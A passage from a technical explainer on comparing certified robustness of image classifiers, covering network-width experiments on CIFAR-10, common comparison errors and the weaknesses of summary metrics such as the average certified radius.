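Kaulen and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, using CNN7 at half, standard and double width, as well as five- and nine-layer networks. The double-width network did well across the trade-off, but no design was best everywhere. With SABR training, more than half of the combined front came from the standard-width network, mostly where certified accuracy was high. The five-layer network contributed one point with MTL-IBP and one with CROWN-IBP.

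They call the experiment preliminary and warn that its limit of 300 seconds per image may favour smaller networks. The standard network may have had a further advantage, since one of their tables lists a limit of 1,000 seconds for it. However, this effect may be small, because cutting that limit to 100 seconds hardly changed which settings were on the standard network's fronts.

A network can also reach the front by luck, because the search trains each setting only once. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected CIFAR-10 settings from three random starts, some settings did worse on average than others on both measures. To compare sizes, researchers should therefore select the settings first and then measure accuracy on newly trained networks.

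### Common errors and their signs

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The networks' radii use different pixel scales | The curves differ by a constant factor in the radius, such as 255 |
| One result leaves out misclassified images | Its curve starts at 100% instead of at clean accuracy |
| The comparison uses one radius although the curves cross | The ranking reverses at other radii |
| Undecided images count as broken for the larger network only | Its attack accuracy is far above its certified accuracy, and a longer time limit narrows the gap |
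| One network trains for too short a time | Its training loss is still falling at the end, and more training changes the ranking |

Pixel scales can also differ by less obvious factors. Many programs subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation, which is about 0.31 for MNIST, so a radius of 0.1 on that scale is only 0.031 on the scale from 0 to 1. One way to check the scale is to measure accuracy at a radius of 0.5, where no classifier can exceed 11.35% on the full test set. A higher figure means that the scale or the calculation is wrong.

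Attack accuracy helps show how much undecided images could affect a comparison. Suppose a small network has a certified accuracy of 90% and an attack accuracy of 91%, while a large one has 85% and 95%. The large network could be anywhere from 6 points less robust to 5 points more robust than the small one.

Unequal training is harder to detect from published results, so the training curves should accompany the final accuracies.

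### Summary numbers for a curve

The radius at which certified accuracy falls to 50% is easy to understand, but it does not describe the rest of the curve. Suppose network A is certified on every image up to a radius of 0.1 and on none beyond it, while network B is certified on half the images up to 0.2 and on the other half at no radius. B has the larger 50% radius, 0.2 against 0.1, although half its images have no guarantee against even tiny changes.

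This number also has a sampling error, which depends on how steep the curve is. For a log-normal curve like the one fitted to relu_9_200, with a median critical radius of 0.064, a sample of 95 images gives a 95% interval of about ±0.008. That is wider than most of the differences between the better networks in the twelve-network study.

The area under the curve, or the average certified radius with misclassified images counted as zero, is 0.1 for both A and B, so it does not distinguish them. Very large radii on a few images can also raise it substantially. A classifier that labels every image "1" is correct on 11.35% of the test set, and no perturbation can change its answer, so its area up to a radius of 1 is 0.1135. For relu_4_1024, which had the largest mean critical radius of the twelve networks, the area is about 0.064. Stopping at a radius of 0.2 reduces the constant classifier's area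 to 0.023, so the ranking can depend on the upper limit.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that the ranking can also depend on how much computation goes into certification. Its example has two equally common classes and noise with σ = 1. One classifier always gives the same label, and the other correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image.

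| Noisy samples per image | Average radius, constant classifier | Average radius, 90% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking reverses twice even though neither classifier changes. A verifier's time limit could similarly change how networks rank by area under an ℓ∞ curve, since a longer limit may raise one network's certified accuracy more than another's.

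On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues found that training methods with higher average radii did worse on hard images than simple training with noise. They then reached the highest average radius yet reported on that dataset with a method that discards hard images during training. In their survey, ten papers claimed a new best result with their own models, and seven of those based the claim on the average radius although their certified accuracy was not higher at every radius.

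Publishing the certified radius of each image avoids these problems. Readers can then draw the whole curve, calculate any summary number and run a paired test between two networks.
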